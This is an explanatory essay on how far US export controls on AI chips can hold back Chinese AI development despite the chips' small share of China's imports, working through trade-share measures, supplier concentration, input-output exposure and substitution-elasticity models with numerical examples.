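# How far export controls on AI chips can constrain AI development when the chips are a small share of trade

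## AI chips, export controls and the question of small trade shares

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Export controls like these limit what sellers may ship, to whom and for what use. To ship a controlled item, a seller needs a government licence, which may be refused. American officials said the controls were meant to preserve the US lead in advanced computing and keep the chips from China's armed forces. AI chips are a very small share of China's imports, which raises the question of how far losing such a small import can hold back the development of AI.

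### What AI chips do

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, is essentially a very long list of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers and adds up the results, billions of times. These steps are simple and mostly independent of one another, so a machine can do many of them at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions, while an AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add at the same time. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips and by late 2025 accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei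 design their own.

Companies use these chips mainly for training and inference. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous quantities of text or images, measures the error in its predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, repeating the process for weeks or months on thousands of chips at once. The parameters then stay fixed. In inference, the finished model responds to users' requests, computing each reply one word or fragment of a word at a time, with another pass through the parameters for each. A developer pays for a training run once per model, but the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they set. Developers also use chips for experiments that never become products, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) accordingly divides the largest developers' use into research, training and inference.

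Compute is the computing capacity that all this work draws on. Engineers state a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The work that a training run can do is then roughly

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved

More training compute has generally allowed developers to train more capable models, and the amount used has grown very quickly. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 40% of this growth came from using more chips, 33% from longer training runs and 27% from faster chips. Export controls restrict the number and speed of the chips developers can get, but not how long developers run them.

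AI chips differ so much in speed that a plain count can mislead, so analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, define the unit by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a batch of chips counts as the number of H100s needed to match its combined peak speed. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's speed, so about one and a half of them make one H100e. The roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei produced in 2025 come to about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The world's stock in January 2026 was over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The unit captures only arithmetic speed, so it is a weaker measure of inference capacity, which also depends on memory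 and on the links between chips.

### What the United States set out to deny China

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the controls, published two rules and explained them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. The rules restricted China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, to develop and maintain supercomputers, and to manufacture its own advanced semiconductors. Successive administrations have since tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again. In January 2026 the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed the review of licences for some chips, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers in other countries.

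The Bureau's 2022 announcement gave military and security reasons for the controls, linking the chips to weapons of mass destruction, faster and more accurate military decisions, autonomous weapons systems, and human rights abuses, including surveillance. A second aim appeared within a week, at a public briefing on 13 October. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), the Bureau connected the rules to a speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

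Keeping chips out of weapons programmes and preserving an American lead in AI call for different tests. The first depends on denying chips to particular users, and a weapons programme may need rather few. A lead is relative, so it can grow even while Chinese AI advances at full speed, provided that American AI advances faster. Barath Harithas makes this point in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He treats the controls as one half of a strategy whose other half is American industrial policy and international partnerships, and argues that their target is AI, with semiconductors only the means. He says the goal is to raise the barriers to entry until improvised solutions fail, which does not require a perfect embargo. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute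 Chatham House, describes the purpose as slowing Chinese AI and buying time for the United States, but argues that the controls will largely fail to do so. These analysts' readings of the policy are more specific than anything in the official texts of 2022, and the choice between them affects what would count as success.

Reducing China's trade is not an aim of the export controls, and lost sales cost American sellers money. The US chip designer AMD took an $800 million charge in 2025 after new controls stopped exports of a chip it had adapted for China, as You and colleagues note. American officials have also tried to keep the restrictions away from ordinary commerce. The rule of November 2026 exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).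 The Commerce Department said in a statement on the rule that the government was committed to the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### A small trade and three questions

The main AI chip Nvidia sold in China in 2024 was the H20, a heavily downgraded model made for that market. Analysts cited in a Reuters report, which You and colleagues use for their own price estimates, estimated shipments of about one million units and revenue of over $12 billion. China imported $2.58 trillion of goods in 2025, the same as in 2024, according to *China posts strong growth in goods exports and flat import performance* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The H20 sales equal about 0.5% of that.

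The $12 billion leaves out other companies' chips, smuggled chips and the servers around them, but even tripling it would raise the share only to about 1.4%. Although AI chips are a small share of imports, chips and the computing time to run them are the largest expense of the industry that the controls are meant to affect. Epoch AI found that these take 54% to 62% of total spending at leading AI companies whose spending can be broken down.

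Much of the argument over the controls runs together three separate questions.

Analysts can work out the dollar value of the AI chip trade, with some difficulty, from customs records and company accounts. That figure indicates how much revenue sellers stand to lose and how much money buyers would have to redirect, but not what buyers do with the chips.

How hard a good is to replace depends on whether other sellers exist, how quickly they can expand and how good their product is. A country that spends billions on soybeans from one supplier can usually buy from another at some extra cost, but a power station that lacks one small turbine part may stand idle until the part arrives. China has a domestic supplier of AI chips in Huawei, but its output is small. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI compute at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

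Even an irreplaceable input may matter less than it seems if engineers can learn to use less of it. Chinese developers can look for more efficient training methods, train for longer, use chips bought before the controls, or rent computing time abroad. Chatham House rests most of its case on such adaptations. It accepts that the controls appear to limit the computing resources of Chinese companies, but points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, still released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by managing memory better and using synthetic data. This is good evidence that a shortage of chips does not make models proportionally worse, but weaker evidence that the shortage had no effect, since nobody observed what DeepSeek would have built with several times the compute, and American developers can adopt efficient methods too.

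Answering one of these questions therefore does little to answer the others. The small trade share concerns the first, but people on both sides of the debate have some reason to apply it more widely. Skeptics of the controls may think a half-percent import is too small to matter. Supporters may take the same figure as proof that the policy costs little, which is closer to the truth for trade as a whole but doesn't show that the cost is small for a chip company with a large Chinese business.

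### What it could mean to constrain AI

"Constrain" is an elastic word, and the controls could succeed in one sense while failing in another.

The most demanding sense of constraining AI development is stopping Chinese developers from building models at the frontier, the highest level of capability anyone has reached. A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to whether controls can do this, because the country needs only one laboratory with enough compute, and Harithas argues that Beijing could pool its chips to supply one. Writing when the largest American training cluster held about 100,000 chips, he judged that China could probably already match it, and might keep pace as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. He expected pooling to fail if a single frontier model came to need millions of chips, as some forecast for 2030. His figures are projections from an early stage of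 the build-up, and the later part of his argument depends on training runs continuing to grow as they have. Still, his argument suggests that a stock of chips large enough for today's frontier may be far too small four years later.

Delay is a more modest effect, and probably what most people mean by a lead. By the formula above, a laboratory with half the chips needs twice as long for the same training run if it uses them equally well. The delay may not appear at once. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. On that evidence, a developer cut off from new chips could continue frontier work with its existing ones for some time, and a ban might well have no visible effect after a year.

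The controls could also leave Chinese developers able to do everything their rivals do, but at a higher price. Computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years across chip generations, so a buyer limited to chips five years behind the best would pay about four times as much per calculation at launch prices, and would use more electricity as well. Since compute is more than half of a leading AI company's spending, even a doubling of its price would raise the cost of the same work by more than half. Whether that amounts to a constraint depends on who pays. A start-up might give up, while a state that regards AI as a strategic priority can cover the difference for a long time, though this leaves less money for other things.

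Finally, the controls could limit the scale on which China uses AI, whatever the quality of its models. A developer can finish training a model and then lack the chips to serve all its users. Chatham House holds that the contest is increasingly about how fast AI spreads through an economy, and that smaller models suited to particular tasks need less advanced hardware. The point about smaller models supports its scepticism about chip controls, but the point about spread weakens it, because every additional user and task takes inference capacity. Demand for that capacity is also climbing with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity for this sort of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw compute. Chinese laboratories might match American ones on benchmarks even if Chinese companies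 and ministries could run far fewer copies of the models, and comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal the difference.

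## What trade-share measures record

The figure of about 0.5% for Nvidia's H20 is an import share, the simplest measure of how much a country relies on a foreign good. Economists also compare trade with the size of the economy, count a product's suppliers, and trace the foreign parts in goods made at home. These measures use different data and can rank the same product very differently.

### Share of imports and share of GDP

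The import share of a good is a plain fraction:

import share = value of the good imported in a year ÷ value of all goods imported in that year

Customs agencies record the declared value of nearly everything that crosses a border, which provides the denominator of a trade share. The numerator is harder to find for AI chips because international customs statistics have no category for them, so analysts often use the sellers' accounts. Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, in its fiscal year to January 2025, equal to about 0.7% of China's $2.58 trillion of goods imports in 2024.

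The result is higher than the H20's share partly because Nvidia's total includes other products, such as gaming graphics cards. It also measures sales rather than imports. Nvidia assigned that revenue to countries by the customer's billing address, so a chip billed in Hong Kong counted as Chinese revenue wherever it ended up, while a chip billed to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore did not.

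The share was no larger in late 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20, came to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That is a little under 0.4% of China's quarterly imports, which were about $645 billion at the 2025 rate. Some of the chips may never have cleared customs on the mainland. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push local companies towards Chinese chips. Large numbers are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong.

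A low share in 2026 is therefore partly a result of US and Chinese policy. The import share measures what buyers bought under the rules in force, so a fully effective ban would reduce it to zero just when buyers felt the loss most. Customs records can't show Chinese companies' full demand, which is how much they would have spent on AI chips without US controls and Beijing's own restrictions. The 2024 revenue figure isn't an unrestricted baseline either, because the United States had already banned exports of the better chips to China.

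The second common measure sets a country's trade against its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces in a year after subtracting the inputs used up on the way:

trade share of GDP = (exports + imports) ÷ GDP

Economists use the ratio of trade to GDP as a rough gauge of how open an economy is. AI chips look even smaller when compared with GDP, since Nvidia's revenue from China equals about 0.09% of China's roughly $19 trillion GDP. But trade figures include the full price of a good each time it crosses a border, while GDP includes only the value added at each stage. A factory that imports $700 of parts and exports a finished phone for $1,000 adds $1,700 to its country's trade and only $300 to its GDP. A country that assembles electronics for the world will therefore look very dependent on trade, whether or not anyone could cut off something it needs. And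 since the ratio adds up all goods, a country could lose access to every AI chip without the ratio visibly changing.

### Why customs codes cannot isolate AI chips

Customs agencies sort goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of some 5,000 products, each with a six-digit code. Two codes come close to AI hardware. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers, and code 847180 covers servers and related machines. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the online trade-data platform OEC, uses them as stand-ins for AI chips and servers and puts 2023 world imports at $304 billion for the chip code and $35 billion for the server code.

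Most of the $304 billion probably has little to do with AI. The code for processors also covers the chips that run phones, laptops, cars and washing machines, because it classifies products by type, regardless of speed or use. World Trade Atlas, a website that groups similar codes to map the AI supply chain, warns that they cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. It also points out that dollar values mix price and quantity, so a rise in chip prices can look like a rise in the number of chips bought. An accelerator shipped alone may count as a processor, but once a factory has mounted it in a server, it travels under a different code and its price is included in the server's. OEC found that world imports of servers grew by 53% between 2020 and 2023, but the code doesn't show how much of that growth came from AI machines.

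Countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips, but their exports are hard to identify in international data because BACI, a widely used database built from countries' customs reports, lists Taiwan under "Other Asia".

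There is no agreed category for AI chips, so the size of the trade depends on what an analyst includes. China's customs agency put imports of integrated circuits, meaning chips of every kind, at about $385 billion in 2024. Counting all of them gives a share of trade about 30 times that of the H20 alone.

| What the figure counts | Value | Share of China's goods imports |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 sales in 2024 (analysts' estimate) | over $12 billion | about 0.5% |
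| All Nvidia revenue from China and Hong Kong, year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | about 0.7% |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | about 0.4% of a quarter's imports |
| Chips of every kind, 2024 | about $385 billion | about 15% |

The last row overstates the trade at stake because it includes memory chips and simple controllers, which the US rules mostly don't restrict. Anyone who argues from "China's chip imports" should say which row they mean, because readers will see the policy very differently if the share is 15% rather than 0.5%.

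The share also depends on the country. Epoch AI's explorer of AI chip imports, which combines customs records with data on domestic production, estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The United States imports most of its AI hardware, and broad counts of AI-related goods, which add servers and other equipment to the chips, now make up a large part of US imports. But broad counts can also include goods unrelated to AI. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, publish a monthly series of the world's AI imports, which falls by about a sixth between its first month, January 2022, and February. The short month and the Lunar New Year holiday explain this drop better than a fall in demand for AI, which suggests that the series includes a good deal of ordinary electronics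 trade.

### Counting the suppliers

An import share measures how much of a product a country buys, while concentration measures show how many sellers it buys from. A product can have a small import share and still be very highly concentrated. In one example from the semiconductor industry, the United States is the dependent buyer. China provides a little more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), but it has some 90% of the rare earths, a group of metals, that chip production requires.

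The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, an economist squares each supplier's share of the market and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 when a single supplier has the whole market and 1/n when n suppliers have equal shares, so five equal suppliers give 0.2. Because the index squares each share, large suppliers count for much more than small ones. The consultancy Chmura reports that 94% of US imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), which include most Nvidia AI chips, came from Taiwan as of January 2026. Taiwan alone contributes 0.94², or about 0.88, and the remaining 6% can add very little.

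The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has built a test for risky trade links around this index. The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions* describes a critical dependency as a trade flow that is highly important, economically or otherwise, has a high risk of disruption, and has few alternative suppliers or substitute products. OECD economists treat an index above 0.2 as relatively high, while accepting that no objective threshold exists. They calculate the index both for world exports of a product and for each country's imports of it. They classify a link as a bilateral dependency when more than 10% of a country's imports of a product come from one partner and its imports of that product are highly concentrated overall.

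Comparing the two calculations helps to show whether a country could change suppliers. A country that buys from two suppliers while twenty others export the same product can probably switch, because its concentration reflects geography, trade agreements or taste. It has no alternative if the whole world buys from one place. The 94% for American GPU imports looks like the second case, since Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips.

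But concentration alone is a poor warning sign. The OECD found that about 30% of products have relatively concentrated exports worldwide, and that the most concentrated tend to be textiles and footwear, which rarely appear on lists of strategic goods. Losing a shoe supplier is a minor problem because factories in many countries can learn to make shoes. The index therefore covers only part of the OECD's own definition. Judging how much a product matters requires knowledge of the industries that use it, and the OECD recommends consulting industry experts for this.

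The index can also misidentify which country controls China's chip supply, because it uses shares by country and customs agencies generally assign a good to the country that made it. An Nvidia chip designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan enters China's statistics as a Taiwanese product. In these data, China's riskiest chip supplier would be Taiwan, and the United States might rank well down the list, although the American government decides whether the chip may be sold. The index also covers only goods that cross a border. A company in Shenzhen that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center imports a service, so its reliance on those chips doesn't appear in goods statistics.

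### Foreign inputs inside other inputs

Countries also depend on goods that they never import directly. A Canadian factory may sell an American carmaker a component containing Chinese electronics, and trade statistics will record the sale as an American import from Canada. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) tried to measure this indirect dependence. It calls the ordinary count, which attributes goods to the seller's country, "face value" exposure, and the full count, which includes indirect dependence, "look-through" exposure.

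Tracing suppliers firm by firm soon becomes unmanageable. One investigation that Baldwin and colleagues cite found that General Motors had 856 direct suppliers and about 18,000 further down the chain. So they used input-output tables, which group firms into sectors and record how much each sector in each country buys from every other. Suppose that a table A lists these purchases per dollar of the buyer's output. A itself gives the direct inputs, A multiplied by A gives the inputs of those inputs, and each further multiplication goes back another step:

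total inputs required = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The sum on the left has infinitely many terms, but the expression on the right gives its exact value in one calculation. Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief matrix, after Wassily Leontief, who developed the method.

In a hypothetical example, an American car industry spends 20 cents on Canadian components for every dollar of cars. The Canadian firms spend 30 cents on Chinese electronics for every dollar of components, and the Chinese firms spend 25 cents on Chinese metal for every dollar of electronics. At face value, the American industry has no exposure to China. On a look-through basis, its exposure is 6 cents of electronics (0.20 × 0.30) plus 1.5 cents of metal (0.06 × 0.25), or 7.5 cents per dollar of cars. The method adds up sales at each step, so it counts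 the metal twice, once on its own and once inside the electronics. The figure is therefore better for comparing countries than as a literal share of the price.

Using input-output tables, Baldwin and colleagues found that American manufacturers rely on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much more than conventional trade data suggest. Total foreign reliance remained modest even after this correction, because over 80% of the inputs that American industry uses come from the United States. They therefore concluded that concerns about supply chains, and policies to address them, should focus on individual products rather than manufacturing as a whole.

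The method Baldwin and colleagues use is of limited use for AI chips because their trade tables are too broad and too old. The tables cover 65 countries, divide American manufacturing into 17 sectors and stop in 2018, before the present boom. They put an H100 in the same electronics sector as televisions. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD working paper, uses newer tables that separate semiconductors from the rest of the computer and electronics industry, but the new sector still mixes AI chips with every other kind. To prevent disruption to a particular good, Baldwin and colleagues recommend tracing its supply chain firm by firm, and they give semiconductors as their example. Even that approach can miss shortages that start in another industry. In 2020 American carmakers ran short of chips because demand for equipment to work from home had soared, which a study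 of only the carmakers' own suppliers would not have predicted.

National accounting adds a difficulty particular to AI. Input-output tables trace intermediate inputs, the parts and services that firms use up in making something else, such as a chip soldered into a phone. A server that a cloud company installs and uses for years counts as investment, and the standard calculation does not follow it further. The table can therefore trace an AI chip into the factory that builds the server, but it does not cover the chip's use in the data center, which is what export controls target.

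The tables also don't show how easily firms can replace what they lose, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Baldwin and colleagues give the example of the American textile industry, which relies heavily on inputs that come from China or contain Chinese materials. It could often change suppliers quickly because so many countries export textiles. Truck transmissions would be harder to replace, even if their look-through figure were the same.

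### An exposure estimate for semiconductors

Epoch AI's October 2026 report *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, by Daniel Carey, applies input-output tables directly to chips, tracing them to the industries that depend on them. Carey then models a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling in which trade ties between the American and Chinese sides break. He estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

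This kind of calculation adds up the chips each industry buys and the chips inside its other inputs, then removes one source of supply to see how much production relied on it. China assembles a large part of the world's phones, computers and other electronics, which is the most likely reason for its higher exposure. The finding contradicts the impression that a small import share gives, since it covers all chips and everything built with them. But the ratio doesn't give the size of either country's loss, and if the American loss were tiny, a Chinese loss 2.7 times as large might still be bearable.

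Estimates of a war over Taiwan also show a larger loss for China than for the United States, but the gap is smaller. A Bloomberg Economics study reported in Insurance Journal (2026) estimates that a war between the two countries over the island would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. China would lose 11% of its GDP and the United States 6.6%, so China's loss as a share of GDP would be about 1.7 times the American one. Bloomberg's ratio includes the effects of broken trade and financial panic as well as missing chips, so neither ratio can be used to correct the other.

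Both kinds of estimate depend on an assumption about whether inputs can be replaced. In its basic form, the input-output method holds the proportions of inputs fixed, so a factory with 40% fewer chips makes 40% fewer products. Bloomberg Economics used a similar rule in an earlier version of its war scenario, printed in The Columbian. It assumed that all production using semiconductors would fall in line with the supply of chips, which cut output of smartphones and other advanced electronics with cutting-edge processors by 60%. Its economists said a key uncertainty was the possibility of replacing, working around or stockpiling Taiwanese chips. Where factories have such options, assuming fixed proportions exaggerates the damage. Exposure figures weighted by value can understate it, because a cheap part adds little to the total even if production stops without it.

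A Taiwan shock and decoupling also differ from the export controls. A Taiwan shock takes advanced chips away from everyone, including American companies, which get nearly all their imported GPUs from the island. The export controls keep only the best chips from one country's buyers. Decoupling is closer to the controls because it divides the two sides, but it covers far more goods. The 2.7 figure is good evidence of Chinese industry's reliance on chips in general, but rather weak evidence of what happens to an AI laboratory that cannot buy the H200.

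The data needed to build the same kind of model for the chip controls may not exist. The model would have to include which Chinese companies rent which chips from which cloud providers and in what quantity, how many chips smugglers bring in, and how readily a developer can replace an Nvidia chip with a Huawei one. Estimates of chip sales have improved, but they include little about who the buyers are.

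Trade-share measures miss a large part of China's AI chip supply. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented capacity abroad accounts for nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips for another fifth. On those figures, more than two fifths of the supply reaches Chinese developers outside normal, licensed trade. Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled through 2025 totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents.

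The objection is strong against any model that claims a precise result, but weaker against rough limits. If renting provides about a quarter of China's compute, cutting it off entirely would at first remove about a quarter, and an analyst can say so without knowing who the tenants are. It is harder to bound how much of that loss Chinese companies could then make up, because that depends on how well their engineers can work with fewer or worse chips, which trade statistics don't measure.

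## Why losing a small input can cost a lot

Economists have a general rule that the cost of a shortage is proportional to the input's share of spending. The rule works for small shortages, but it can fail badly when most of an input disappears at once and buyers have no substitute. It therefore doesn't establish that a half-percent import is too small to matter.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten proved the rule in 1978 for a competitive economy, one in which no seller is large enough to set prices:

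percentage change in GDP = (producer's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage change in the producer's efficiency

Suppose oil sales equal 2% of GDP and oil producers become 1% less efficient, so they get 1% less oil from the same workers and machines. GDP then falls by about 0.02%. Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that for a small change in a competitive economy, only the sales share matters, not who uses the oil or how easily they can switch to gas or coal. Buyers keep buying oil until the last barrel is worth just what they pay for it, so the price measures what the economy loses with one barrel fewer.

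Economists apply similar reasoning to imported inputs, using their share of national spending. Nvidia's H20 sales in China in 2024 equaled about 0.06% of Chinese GDP, so by this rule losing a tenth of them would have cost China roughly 0.006% of GDP. That is a reasonable estimate of how a small loss would affect the whole economy.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare Walmart and electricity to challenge the wider use of Hulten's theorem. Each has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so under the theorem an equal shock to either should do equal damage. But if Walmart closed, its customers could go to other shops, while a long power cut would stop factories, hospitals and the other shops as well. The theorem is a first-order approximation, which replaces the curve relating output to supply with the straight line that touches it at today's level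 of supply. The line gets less accurate as supply moves away from that level.

The curve bends because scarcity changes prices. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so buyers spend more of their income on what is left. Each further unit lost then costs more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi derive a correction which, for a single input, amounts to averaging its share before and after the shock:

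percentage change in GDP ≈ ½ × (share before + share after) × percentage change in the producer's efficiency

Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, according to Baqaee. Accounting for this rise nearly triples Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of the world output lost to the oil shocks of the 1970s, from 0.23% to 0.61%.

### Cutting an input by 90%

The averaging formula requires the input's share after the shock, which nobody can observe beforehand. To estimate a loss in advance, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use one with two inputs, a scarce one and everything else. With output measured against its level before the shortage, it becomes

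Y/Y₀ = [a × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y/Y₀ is the fraction of output that remains, a is the scarce input's original share of costs, and g is the fraction of that input still available. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of their inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. If the scarce input doubles in price compared with everything else, buyers halve their relative use of it when σ is 1, but reduce it by only 13% when σ is 0.2. When σ is 0, they can't change the mix at all. When σ is 1, the formula simplifies to Y/Y₀ = gᵃ.

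If an input makes up 1% of costs and 90% of it disappears, g is 0.1. At an elasticity of 1, output is 0.1 to the power 0.01, or 97.7% of its former level, a loss of 2.3%. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and 0.1 to the power −1 is 10. The sum in the brackets is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 = 1.09, so output is 1 ÷ 1.09, or 91.7% of its former level, a loss of 8.3%. The same calculation gives a loss of 68% at an elasticity of 0.2.

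| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost: input is 1% of costs, cut by 20% | Output lost: input is 1% of costs, cut by 90% | Output lost: input is 50% of costs, cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 8.3% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 68% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 87% | 90% |
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 90% |

At an elasticity of 1, the input's share of spending stays at 1% however scarce it gets, so Hulten's theorem remains exact. At 0.5, the 90% cut raises the share to 9%, and at 0.2 it raises it to 99%. At 0.2, the scarce input limits production almost entirely, so a little more of anything else adds almost nothing to output.

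The size of the cut matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.2, losing a fifth of the input reduces output by 0.4%, while losing nine tenths reduces it by 68%. Users can absorb the first losses by dropping the least valuable uses and making small adjustments, but these options soon run out. An industry that copes easily with a moderate shortage may therefore do very badly in a severe one.

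Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found elasticities of substitution between different inputs, and between inputs and labor, well below 1 and sometimes very close to zero over a few years or less. Those studies cover broad industries, and economists have not settled on an elasticity for AI compute, so nobody can say with much confidence which row of the table applies to AI developers.

### The developer's costs as the denominator

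The elasticity matters much less when the input is a large part of costs. The last column of the table is closer to the position of an AI developer, since compute accounts for more than half of spending at leading AI companies. If compute is half of a developer's costs, losing 90% of it reduces output by 68% at an elasticity of 1 and by 90% at an elasticity of 0. For an input that is 1% of costs, the same range of elasticities gives losses from 2.3% to 90%. Even if developers could replace compute quite easily, at an elasticity of 2, they would lose 57% of their output.

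Losing a small import can therefore do great damage in two cases. The import may be a small part of its users' costs but almost impossible to replace, like the electricity that keeps a hospital open. Or it may be a small share of national trade only because few companies use it, but dominate those companies' costs. AI chips clearly fit the second case, however easy or hard they are to replace.

So chips' share should be measured against the activity that the policy targets. Their national share is appropriate for estimating the effect on Chinese GDP, but for AI development the relevant figure is their share of the cost of developing and running AI. Tarek Hassan, an economist at Boston University, made a similar distinction about gas in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), where he observed that a cut in gas supplies could be a major shock to the chemical company BASF without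 being one for the German economy.

The example uses developers' spending on compute, which includes rented computing time and with it some electricity and buildings, so chips alone are a smaller share. Epoch AI's figures come from leading AI companies as a group, and Chinese developers may divide their budgets differently. The 90% cut is an illustration. If developers lost half their compute instead, output would fall by 29% at an elasticity of 1. Output here means the quantity of AI work a company can do, such as experiments run and users served, and the best model's performance may fall by much less.

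### How much the suppliers control

Removing some sellers of an input need not remove the input, because buyers can turn to those that remain. The CES function describes this too, with the different suppliers' versions as the inputs. Let s be the share of buyers' spending that goes to the suppliers who withdraw, and e the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. The index of what the input costs, allowing for the poorer fit of the remaining versions, rises by a factor of

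(1 − s)^(−1/(e−1))

A CES price index is a sum with one term per supplier, raised to the power −1/(e−1), where e is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. Each supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of spending, so when suppliers with share s leave, the sum shrinks to (1 − s) of its former size and the index is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/(e−1)). If e = 3 and the suppliers that leave had half of spending, the index is multiplied by 0.5^(−½), or about 1.4.

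| Share of spending with the suppliers who withdraw | Price factor, e = 6 | Price factor, e = 3 | Price factor, e = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | 370 |

The increase gets steeper towards the bottom of the table. At an elasticity of 3, a group of suppliers with half the market can raise buyers' costs by about 40%, while a group with 99% can raise them tenfold. The damage to each buyer then depends on the input's share of its costs. If the input's price rises to 3.2 times its old level and its users have an elasticity of 1, a company that spends half its budget on the input pays 78% more for each unit of output, and a company that spends 1% on it pays about 1% more.

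The formula probably understates the cost of abruptly losing AI chips, because it assumes the remaining suppliers can sell any quantity at their old prices. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and cannot expand production quickly. Until it catches up, supply would be rationed for many buyers, whatever price the formula gives.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use the same price factor to measure the power that one country has over another. They study coercion, in which a dominant country threatens to withhold inputs unless foreign companies or governments do as it asks. A target will comply only if that costs less than losing the inputs, so the size of the potential loss limits what the dominant country can demand. In the simpler of their two versions,

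power = k × sum over sectors of Ω × 1/(1 − h) × log[1 − R + R × (1 − ω)^((h−1)/(e−1))]

Ω is the sector's share of the target's spending, R is the share of that spending that goes abroad, and ω is the share of the foreign supply that the dominant country controls. The elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers is e. The elasticity between foreign and domestic versions is h, which Clayton and colleagues set at half of e because domestic versions are worse substitutes. The constant k, equal to 4 in their calculations, converts higher costs into lost profits.

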